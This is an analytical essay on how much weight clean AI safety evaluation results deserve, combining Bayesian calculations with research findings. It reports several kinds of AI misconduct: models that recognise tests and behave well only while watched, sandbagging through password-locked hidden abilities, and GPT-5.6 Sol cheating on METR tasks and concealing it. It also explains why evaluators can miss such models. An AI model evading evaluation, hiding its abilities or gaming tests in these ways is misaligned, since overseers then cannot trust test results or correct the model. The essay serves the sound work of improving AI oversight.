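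Williams and colleagues also stated in advance that their audit might miss a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred in less than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations, but one just below that threshold could still occur about 300 times in ten million replies. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

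Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one response, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys in stages and uses failure-free operation so far to support a cautious prediction about the next short period. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, 1,000 clean uses give a 91% chance that the next 100 will be clean, but only a 50% chance for the next 1,000 and a 0.01% chance for the next ten million. Small stages limit the damage from frequent failures, but they help little if a single failure would be catastrophic.

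### Why repeating tests stops helping

The calculations so far assume that every dangerous model has some chance of setting off the alarm, so enough clean results could bring the risk as low as anyone liked. Suppose instead that none of the tests can detect half of the dangerous models, perhaps because those models recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Of the 100 dangerous models in every 1,000, the tests might eventually catch 50. The other 50 would pass every time, along with the 900 safe models, so the risk would never fall below 50/950, or 5.3%. That is above the break-even risk of 4.8%, so no number of clean results would justify going on.

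If b is the share of dangerous models that are invisible and there are no false alarms, the posterior can't fall below:

p × b / (p × b + 1 − p)

If the prior risk is 10% and the tests cannot detect 20% of dangerous models, clean results cannot lower the risk below 2.2%. The table shows how quickly the risk approaches that floor with each clean result, assuming that each test independently catches 80% of the detectable dangerous models.

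| Clean results in a row | None invisible | 20% invisible | 50% invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Any number | Towards 0% | Never below 2.2% | Never below 5.3% |

By the third clean result, nearly all the remaining risk comes from models that the tests could never have caught. In the example, clean results can justify continuing only if fewer than 45% of dangerous models are invisible to the tests.

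False alarms don't change the floor if dangerous models that the tests can't detect set them off as often as safe models do. If those dangerous models also avoid the innocent mistakes that cause false alarms, further clean results can raise the estimated risk. Suppose half of the dangerous models never set off an alarm, while safe models set one off 10% of the time on each test. Ten clean results would then leave a risk of about 14%, higher than before testing began, because most safe models would have set off at least one false alarm.

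The share b can also express doubt about the tests themselves. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that a dangerous model's fault is one the tests can't find, b is 50%. Such doubt is often reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems with AI agents may appear only in real use. Nobody can measure b by repeating the same tests, because a model with a fault they can't find gets the same clean results as a safe model.

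A larger test set won't lower the floor unless it covers dangers that the old one missed, but a different kind of evidence might. If examining the model's internal workings caught half of the dangerous models that the behavioural tests could never catch, b would fall from 50% to 25% and the floor from 5.3% to 2.7%, low enough to go on. But a second test that the model can recognise as easily as the first may add almost nothing. Kaur makes a similar point about a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. All the tests would then measure that one strategy, which limits how much they can reveal, however many there are.

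### What a developer can claim

A developer with a clean result can truthfully say that the evaluation found no danger. That statement describes only the test's result, and it is true whether the test catches 30% of dangerous models or 80%. Medical reviewers treat the equivalent statement about drugs with caution. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, how many patients it included and for how long, before drawing conclusions from the fact that it found none.

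The developer also needs a prior and a detection probability to say that danger is unlikely. In the example, a clean result on the test with an 80% detection probability supports a 2.4% probability of danger, and anyone who disputes that figure can say which inputs they would change. A low probability of danger may still be above the break-even risk.

To claim that the model has been shown to be safe, the developer must also address dangers the tests didn't cover and changes made after testing. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers the argument that a model, such as OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, is too weak to cause a catastrophe. It notes that later tools can make a model more capable, so the developer has to demonstrate a large margin of safety. The argument becomes harder to make as models improve, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some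 dangerous capabilities.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its full abilities. A clean capability test therefore can't prove that a model is safe, but if the test's detection probability is known, a clean result still lowers the estimated risk by a known amount.

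Kaur advises publishing the strongest claim that the numbers support. If a company tests for a danger thought to occur once in 10,000 prompts and gets 520 clean answers, it could say that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 in 174. That limit is still nearly 60 times the rate it is worried about.

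## Checking whether the test could have found the danger

In the running example, a clean result justifies continuing only if the test catches at least 60% of dangerous models. The developer assumed that it catches 80%, but the true figure may be lower. An unsure developer should use the average of the possibilities. If the test is equally likely to catch 80% or 30%, it catches 55% on average. A clean result then leaves a risk of 5.3%, and the developer has to pause.

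Several small weaknesses can reduce the chance of detection as much as one large one. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models when five conditions hold: testers bring out the model's full ability, the model behaves as it would in use, the tasks are hard enough, nobody changes the model afterwards, and customers use it under the conditions tested. If each condition independently holds for 95% of dangerous models, and the test misses any model for which a condition fails, the detection probability falls to 62%. If each holds for 90%, it falls to 47%, and a clean result leaves a risk of 6.1%.

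### Drawing out what a model can do

A capability score depends on the prompts, tools and computing time that testers give the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, notes that models that fail without tools often succeed once testers set them up better. A score published without those details describes only one set-up.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one way to narrow the gap. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the software that gives it tools and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set and check whether it had enough computing budget to finish. This takes at least one to two weeks per model.

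Prompts that suit one model can also work less well with another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use by showing them transcripts and asking questions about each. Earlier researchers had used the same five questions for every model, chosen because they worked well for one OpenAI model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a list of 20. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the fixed questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The fixed questions worked about as well as the tailored ones for GPT-5.4, but researchers could not have known that beforehand.

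Even carefully chosen prompts may not reveal everything a model can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model on a single correct answer sometimes raised its score, even when the model had not been deliberately underperforming.

### Recognising a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in the test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and label each as a test or real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It could recognise most of the tests from obvious features of their format.

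A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested otherwise, so the researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of misbehaviour tests, compared with 0.018% of samples from real conversations. These figures may underestimate how often it recognised a test, since a model can do so without writing it down. The rate can also rise during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

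Newer models are generally better at this. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and the models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on the same scale. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

But some tests are much harder for models to recognise than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mixed its staff's real coding sessions with sessions its testing software had produced on ordinary tasks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that every model tried did little better than chance at telling them apart. The institute tested only a few scenarios and still considered recognition a complication for its results. Williams and colleagues had similar success with tests built from real conversations. GPT-5.2 showed signs of treating these conversations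 as tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it expects to be judged, which lowers the detection probability. It may also behave badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, which produces false alarms. The developer needs to know how often recognition makes a dangerous model look safe. In the example, if this happened with a quarter of the dangerous models that the test would otherwise catch, the detection probability would drop from 80% to 60%, and the developer would have no margin left.

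### Underperformance and cheating

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities during a test. Taylor and colleagues list several possible causes. The model might underperform strategically, a malicious developer might train it to underperform, or a failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill might leave the skill hidden but intact. They think today's models would probably struggle to sandbag without being detected by basic monitoring, but future models may not.

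Cheating creates a different problem because it leaves evaluators unsure how to score the results. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Cheating meant exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task prohibited. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

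| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the work honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with skill it didn't show. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful to METR. If a developer had set its alarm at 50 hours, the same runs would have set it off if cheats were counted as successes or left out, but not if they were counted as failures.

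METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

### When the tests run out

Models can also become too capable for a test to measure. Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it was then using. METR (2026) analysed its modelling assumptions and reported that the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The time horizon estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and a different but reasonable way of fitting the curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

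Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours. A 40-hour model and a 400-hour model would both complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so a high score wouldn't show whether a model had passed 100 hours. If the developer treated high scores as alarms, safe models might set off the alarm as often as dangerous ones, in which case an alarm wouldn't change the 10% prior. If the developer didn't treat high scores as alarms, it would miss most of the dangerous models.

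Longer tasks extend the range but take more work to produce. METR usually pays skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes, and a 200-hour task would occupy one person for five working weeks. In the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

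That result fits the opposite complaint, that benchmarks overstate models' abilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's measurements predict. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software checks it. A developer that pauses at a fixed benchmark score may therefore pause unnecessarily over a model that is much less useful in practice than its score suggests.

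### Changes after the test and differences in use

A clean result applies to the model and its safeguards as they were when tested. Stelling and colleagues point out that new ways of attacking a model can make its safeguards out of date even if the model stays the same.

Behaviour can also shift after release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four releases of OpenAI's models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments during those months, so the models themselves may not have been the cause. But a test before release would have missed the effects of those changes too.

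The form of a test also affects its result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers, and that the size of the difference could not be predicted from one format alone. Even a five-point difference equals xAI's entire allowance for restricted questions, which was 1 in 20. The researchers also placed six models inside software that turns a model into an agent. Safety mostly held up when the software kept the content of a request intact, but some models lost far more safety than others when it broke up the request's structure.

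For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators generally test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. The report says it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the risk.

Testers can sometimes make a test more like real use. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents. Using about 120,000 work sessions by OpenAI's staff, they had one model imitate the responses that another model's tools would have given. They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had it pick the real one. With a basic imitation, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool use, and could read from network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

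### Trying the test on models known to be dangerous

The most direct way to measure a detection probability is to run the test on models that are known to have the danger and count how many it catches. If it catches all n of them, the 95% lower limit on the detection probability is the value of d at which:

d^n = 0.05

The table gives the number of models needed to establish the detection probabilities worked out earlier for the running example.

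| Loss if the model is dangerous | Detection probability needed | Known dangerous models, all caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 6 |
| 100 | 92% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | About 370 |

A few misses make a large difference. A test that caught 8 out of 10 would have an estimated detection probability of 80%, but the lower limit would be only 49%. Catching 16 out of 20 would raise the limit to about 60%, which is just enough when the loss is 20.

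Hardly anyone has that many models to try. Williams and colleagues' audit would have caught one new kind of misbehaviour before release, the "calculator hacking" that appeared with GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it covers a single, fairly common behaviour. One catch in one trial gives a lower limit of 5% on the detection rate, at 95% confidence.

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI (a research non-profit) and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could detect models that hide an ability. One team built five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Their better results with the password showed that they had the ability. Another team, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the two. It found one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

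The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training before capability tests, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

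Monitoring a model's internal activity worked better than reading its transcripts, but harmless quirks set off false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which such monitoring worked better on some models than others and did poorly on new types of deception.

The main weakness of this check is that the known models may not resemble the unknown one. A model trained to underperform may reveal its abilities more easily than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. The trained model may also be harder to catch, because it needn't reason about underperforming. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those from a trial round, and one team of investigators. They say this sample is too small to estimate a detection rate.

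### Giving outside testers deeper access

A developer has reasons to prefer that tests find no danger, so a reviewer can ask whether anyone independent ran them and what access they had. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to questions about risk. As conditions of access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its findings before publication. METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

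Longer investigations can find evidence that a test before release would miss. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It covered unreleased models and included interviews with staff, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could have attributed the gains to a single jump.

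But outsiders can't check all of that report, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. An in-depth evaluation also takes time. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original measurements suggested, they grow by more than half in 11 weeks, so the findings may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

Most companies have little independent internal checking. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies they assessed zero for internal audit.

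### Leaving a margin and writing down the alarm

A developer can allow for some of these errors by setting the alarm below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose that level is a time horizon of 100 hours. If the measurement could be too low by a factor of two, the alarm should be at 50 hours. If the next test is three months away and horizons double every four months, the model's successor could have a horizon 1.7 times as long before anyone tests it, so the alarm should be at about 30 hours. If better tools could add another factor of 1.5, the alarm should be at about 20 hours.

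That is above the 16 hours at which METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable results. It may also be too high. The upper end of METR's interval for Sol was 3.5 times its lowest estimate. With that much uncertainty, the alarm would have to be set at about 11 hours, and Sol, at 11.3 hours, would set it off.

A margin causes more false alarms, and its size in hours can be misleading. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The same margin can therefore represent a large gap in ability or a small one. No fixed margin is enough for a model that conceals what it can do, because its score could be arbitrarily far below its ability.

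Whatever level the developer chooses, it should write down beforehand what would count as an alarm. For a test like METR's, that means stating the score, the tools and time allowed, and how to treat cheating and broken runs. METR already had a standard method of counting cheating as failure. A developer without one could look at all three figures for Sol and pick the one that suited it.

Writing down expectations also makes failures visible. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that their forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but not on average, and they reported that the prediction was not supported. The forecasts included a correction to the method made after the model's release but before they looked at the results.

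Company policies are often much looser. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, so it is hard to tell which result would require the company to act. Even a precise list of alarms covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown dangers.

### What tests still catch

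These weaknesses are reasons to trust a clean result less, but they aren't evidence that a particular model is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden capability exists.

Tests also find many problems. Williams and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, and across 60 comparisons their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the estimates predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For prohibited content, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests.

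Developers also have reason to expect some warning before tests fail completely. Fooling a whole set of evaluations takes considerable skill, and a model would probably show other worrying abilities before it acquired that skill. If the developer sets its threshold for pausing low enough, it should stop before it trains a model that can deceive its evaluators. This argument depends on abilities growing gradually. If one training run takes a model from harmless to highly deceptive, there may be no intermediate model to trigger a pause.

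METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing it, and had told METR, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If a developer's tests detect fewer problems, the developer can't tell from that alone whether its models are improving or its tests are failing. It would have to check again whether the tests still catch models known to be dangerous.

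## Deciding whether favourable results should count

A clean result can mean either that the model is safe or that the test no longer works. Ignoring clean results for this reason makes a developer safer only if it keeps development paused in the meantime. It isn't cautious to ignore them and continue development until a test indicates danger.

### Three rules on the same example

An adverse-only rule lets the developer continue development unless a test gives an adverse result. A favourable-evidence rule keeps development paused until there is enough evidence of safety. A two-sided rule allows development to continue if the evidence of safety is strong enough, stops it if the evidence of danger is strong enough, and requires more testing if neither is strong enough.

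In the running example, the developer has a 10% prior and a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and gives false alarms on 10% of safe ones. Under both the adverse-only and favourable-evidence rules, a developer that runs this test goes on after a clean result and pauses after an alarm. The two rules lead to different decisions when the developer hasn't run the test or has run a poor one. In the table, "enough evidence" for the favourable-evidence rule means a test result that leaves the risk below the break-even level of 4.8%. Under the two-sided rule, the developer goes on if the risk is below 4.8% and stops if it is above 20%.

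| Situation | Estimated risk | Adverse-only | Favourable-evidence | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prior, no test | 10% | Go on | Pause | Test |
| 10% prior, clean result on a test that catches 30% | 8% | Go on | Pause | Test again |
| 10% prior, clean result | 2.4% | Go on | Go on | Go on |
| 10% prior, alarm | 47% | Pause | Pause | Stop |
| 2% prior, no test | 2% | Go on | Pause | Go on |
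| 2% prior, clean result | 0.5% | Go on | Go on | Go on |
| 2% prior, alarm | 14% | Pause | Pause | Test again |

With a 10% prior, a developer following the adverse-only rule would continue without a test, even though continuing has an expected value of −1.1. With a 2% prior, a developer following the favourable-evidence rule would wait for a test, even though continuing already has an expected value of about +0.6.

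The right default therefore depends on the prior probability that a model is dangerous. With a 10% prior, the default is to pause, and only a clean result changes that decision. An alarm raises the risk to 47%, but the developer would have paused anyway. The default with a 2% prior is to continue unless the test raises an alarm. Out of 1,000 models with that prior, the test would raise an alarm on 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so 14% of the models that triggered an alarm would be dangerous.

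In general, a result matters to the decision when it can move the estimate across the break-even risk. For the test in the example, this condition gives four ranges.

| Prior | Default | Result that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6% | Go on | None |
| 0.6% to 4.8% | Go on | Alarm |
| 4.8% to 18% | Pause | Clean result |
| Above 18% | Pause | None |

The two-sided rule is most useful after a surprising alarm. At a risk of 14%, the developer can run a second, independent test of the same quality. A clean result would lower the risk to 3.5%, and another alarm would raise it to 57%. How far apart to set the two limits depends on what another test costs.

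A strict adverse-only rule has no such correction and no way to end a pause, because only favourable evidence could end one. It also gives developers a reason not to look for risks, so its strictness depends on which tests they have to run. Stelling and colleagues quote one company's commitment to pause if it identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". They scored the commitment at 25%, noting that clear thresholds would make the decision to pause unambiguous. A company that never looked for such risks could keep this commitment without ever pausing.

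### Why clean results have to count if alarms do

Before running a test, the developer can list the estimates it might end up with. Their average, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the prior. In the example, a clean result has a probability of 83% and an alarm 17%, so:

83% × 2.4% + 17% × 47% = 10%

The test sorts the models but does not change how many are dangerous. Of the 100 dangerous models in every 1,000, it raises an alarm for 80 and misses 20.

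An essay on the website Read the Sequences calls this law "conservation of expected evidence". The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the example, an alarm raises the estimate by 37 percentage points, while a clean result lowers it by less than 8. But the clean result is nearly five times as likely, so the expected rise and fall are both 6.3 points. A clean result may look unimportant next to an alarm simply because everyone expected it.

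If an alarm raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, the absence of an alarm must lower it. A clean result is no evidence only if dangerous and safe models pass the test equally often. In that case they also trigger the alarm equally often, so an alarm is no evidence either.

The essay illustrates the mistake with Spee, who acted as confessor to many people accused of witchcraft. Accusers took it as proof of guilt if an accused woman fled, and said the devil had detained her if she stayed. Someone makes the same error if they treat an alarm as proof of danger and a clean result as proof that the model is hiding something. A developer also makes it by accepting every clean result and blaming every alarm on a fault in the test. Writing down beforehand how far each result would move the estimate makes both forms of the error easier to spot.

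The law also covers the unusual case in which a clean result raises the estimated risk because dangerous models avoid the innocent mistakes that safe ones make. In that case, seeing those mistakes must lower the estimate. How much a clean result should count still depends on the test.

### When silence is evidence

Months of use without trouble are also evidence that an AI model is safe, provided that a dangerous one would probably have caused visible trouble by then. Economists study this kind of learning with "bad news" models. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) modelled firms deciding whether to keep using a machine whose failure rate they don't know. The firms become gradually more optimistic while nothing breaks, and more pessimistic after each breakdown. Keller and Rady give the example of Airbus, which went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries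 were suspected of causing a series of fires on Boeing's 787.

Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance each month of doing something that gives it away, and that a safe model never does. Each quiet month then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) describes the same process with logarithms, so that each quiet period adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the technology is good. To get from a 10% risk (odds of 1 to 9) to the break-even risk (1 to 20), the developer needs:

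ln(20/9) / ln(1/0.9) = 7.6 quiet months

After eight quiet months the risk is just below break-even. If the monthly chance of detection is only 2%, it takes 40.

| Quiet months | Risk with 10% monthly detection | Risk with 2% monthly detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 12 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 24 | 0.9% | 6.4% |

At 10% the developer should be paused, and a model that nobody uses produces no evidence. The months without incidents therefore have to come from use with much less at stake, such as closely monitored work by a few staff.

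The warning also has to come before the harm. Over eight months, a dangerous model in the example would have a 57% chance of showing that it was dangerous. If the first sign were the disaster itself, the developer would have run a 5.7% risk of disaster just to bring its estimate below 4.8%.

A near miss should count as a warning, even if no harm followed. Wasil and co-authors, in *Affirmative safety* (2024), quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman argued that the unexpected erosion of parts was a warning that the equipment wasn't working as designed, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far didn't guarantee there wouldn't be one next time.

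Keller and Rady's firms can take fairly large risks because they can switch back after a breakdown. Suppose that a good machine never fails, a bad one breaks down about once a year at a cost of 10, and the safe alternative costs 1 a year. A firm that had to commit permanently should choose the risky machine only if the chance that it was bad was below 10%. If the firm can switch after the first breakdown and discounts future costs at 5% a year, their formula raises the limit to 70%. But if a breakdown costs 1,000, the limit falls to about 2%, even with the option to switch. Trying something and stopping if it goes wrong is therefore a good policy for replaceable batteries but a poor one when the first failure is a catastrophe.

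The firms also learn from one another's breakdowns, so five firms using the machine learn five times as fast as one. This follows from the model's assumption that the machines are either all good or all bad. A year without failures in one company's AI model is weaker evidence about another company's, because the fault may be in only one of them.

Finding nothing is a bad sign, rather than a good one, when people are looking for good news. In a survey of the field, Horner and Skrzypacz contrast breakdowns with "breakthroughs", successes that can happen only if the technology is good. Suppose researchers start with a 10% probability that a model is unsafe and look for a convincing demonstration that it is safe. If it is safe, they have a 10% chance of finding one each month. After eight months without one, the probability that the model is unsafe should rise to about 20%.

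### Reasons to discount favourable results

Clean results are often weak evidence, which is the most common reason for discounting them, but the detection probability already takes this into account. If a developer assumes a lower detection probability because it distrusts the test, and then reduces the effect of the clean result again out of caution, it counts the same doubt twice.

A better reason is that developers can easily manufacture clean results. Besides using poor prompts or withholding tools, a developer can run several tests and report only the best result. If a dangerous model takes the example's test three times and the results are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once, while a safe model is almost certain to do so. A reader who knew the developer had reported the best of three would put the risk at 5.1%, just above the break-even level, instead of 2.4%.

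Selective reporting weakens alarms too. If a critic ran the test three times and reported only that it had gone off at least once, that report would justify an estimate of 29%, not 47%. But the developer usually controls access to the model, so it has more opportunity to select results than critics do.

The developer gains an advantage from choosing the test even if it reports every result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain this with a prosecutor who reports results truthfully but wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and starts with a 30% probability of guilt. Out of 100 such defendants, a perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30 who are guilty. Suppose the prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those incriminated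 are then guilty. If a 50% probability of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to continue development and a regulator that approves any model whose risk is at most 4.8%. The developer's best choice is a test that passes all 900 safe models and as many dangerous ones as the limit allows, which is 45. The table compares this test with others, assuming that the regulator gains 1 for each safe model approved and loses 20 for each dangerous one.

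| Test | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Regulator's average gain per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The example's test | 810 | 20 | 0.41 |
| The developer's best choice | 900 | 45 | 0 |
| A perfect test | 900 | 0 | 0.90 |

The test the developer prefers gets 94.5% of models approved, more than a perfect test would, but the regulator gains nothing from it on average. The regulator isn't making a mistake about any one model, because each model it approves has a 4.8% risk.

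Knowing about the selection isn't enough to prevent it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that, under general conditions, someone who can choose experiments and withhold results does just as well as if they had committed in advance to an experiment and to reporting its result, even when the other side knows that results may be missing. One condition is that the other side can respond to withheld evidence by doing something the persuader doesn't want, such as keeping the pause in place.

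A regulator can do better by choosing the test itself or by setting a limit stricter than the break-even risk. If it approved models only at a risk of 1% or less, the developer's best test could pass at most nine dangerous models with the 900 safe ones, and the regulator's average gain would rise to 0.72. This is a good argument for a higher standard when the developer supplies the evidence, but the regulator has to stick to it. Approving a model whose test result shows a 4% risk looks worthwhile in that one case, but it also shows the next developer that a weaker test is enough to get approval.

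### What happens if they never count

A strict limit leads to better tests only if developers can meet it. If no result could ever end a pause, developers would spend money on better tests and gain nothing from them. They would also have a reason to avoid the tests they already have, because any result that triggered a pause would stop their work for good.

A developer that ignored clean results would never release a paused model, although with a 10% prior probability of danger, 900 of every 1,000 paused models would be safe. This rule would prevent more harm than continuing without a test, but it would do worse than acting on the test results. If less careful rivals continued development, a permanent pause might not prevent the disaster.

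A workable rule specifies what evidence would end the pause. It can still require the developer to list its tests in advance, publish every result and let someone else choose some of the tests. These precautions make favourable results harder to fake while letting them count as evidence.

### If-then commitments and conditional pauses

Most proposals for AI combine an adverse-only rule for starting a pause with a favourable-evidence rule for ending it. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky called one version "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer commits to delaying release or development until certain protections are in place.

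His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "tripwire" is the point at which a malicious person would have a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of succeeding with the model's help. He pictures someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model could do this would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get such help from it and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal its weights.

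The most direct test, asking novices to make and release a weapon, is out of the question. Karnofsky suggested harmless substitutes, such as having novices work with a pathogen that can't spread between people. In another experiment, a human expert would play the part of a future AI and advise novices over chat. Researchers could then turn the hardest moments in those conversations into quick tests for real models.

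Evaluators usually give the model tasks that are strictly easier than the dangerous one, such as answering questions about biology. If the model does worse on them than a person without AI, it probably couldn't replace an expert adviser. Failing an easier task is better evidence of safety than failing one as hard as the dangerous task, provided that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. Passing is weaker evidence of danger because the dangerous task is harder, and Karnofsky also warned that a model might pass by repeating memorised solutions.

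If-then commitments let development continue by default, but they still depend heavily on favourable results. The tests are mostly meant to show that a model is still some way from the tripwire, and the developer should act when the model gets close, before it reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He added that the framework probably can't be conservative enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent. In the example's terms, a person with a 50% prior would still see an 18% risk after a clean result, and would want development to pause by default.

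Supporters of conditional pauses argue that waiting until tests show danger would give safety researchers better models to study than stopping earlier would. They also argue that clear evidence of danger would make people more willing to pause, so the pause might last longer. In one version of a conditional pause, a developer would have to stop once its model could do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability on each. The developer could resume only after showing that the associated risks would not arise.

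The break-even calculation justifies changing the standard of proof at the trigger. The risk might be 2% beforehand, which is low enough for work to continue unless there is an alarm. An alarm raises the estimated risk to 14%, so work should then restart only if there is favourable evidence.

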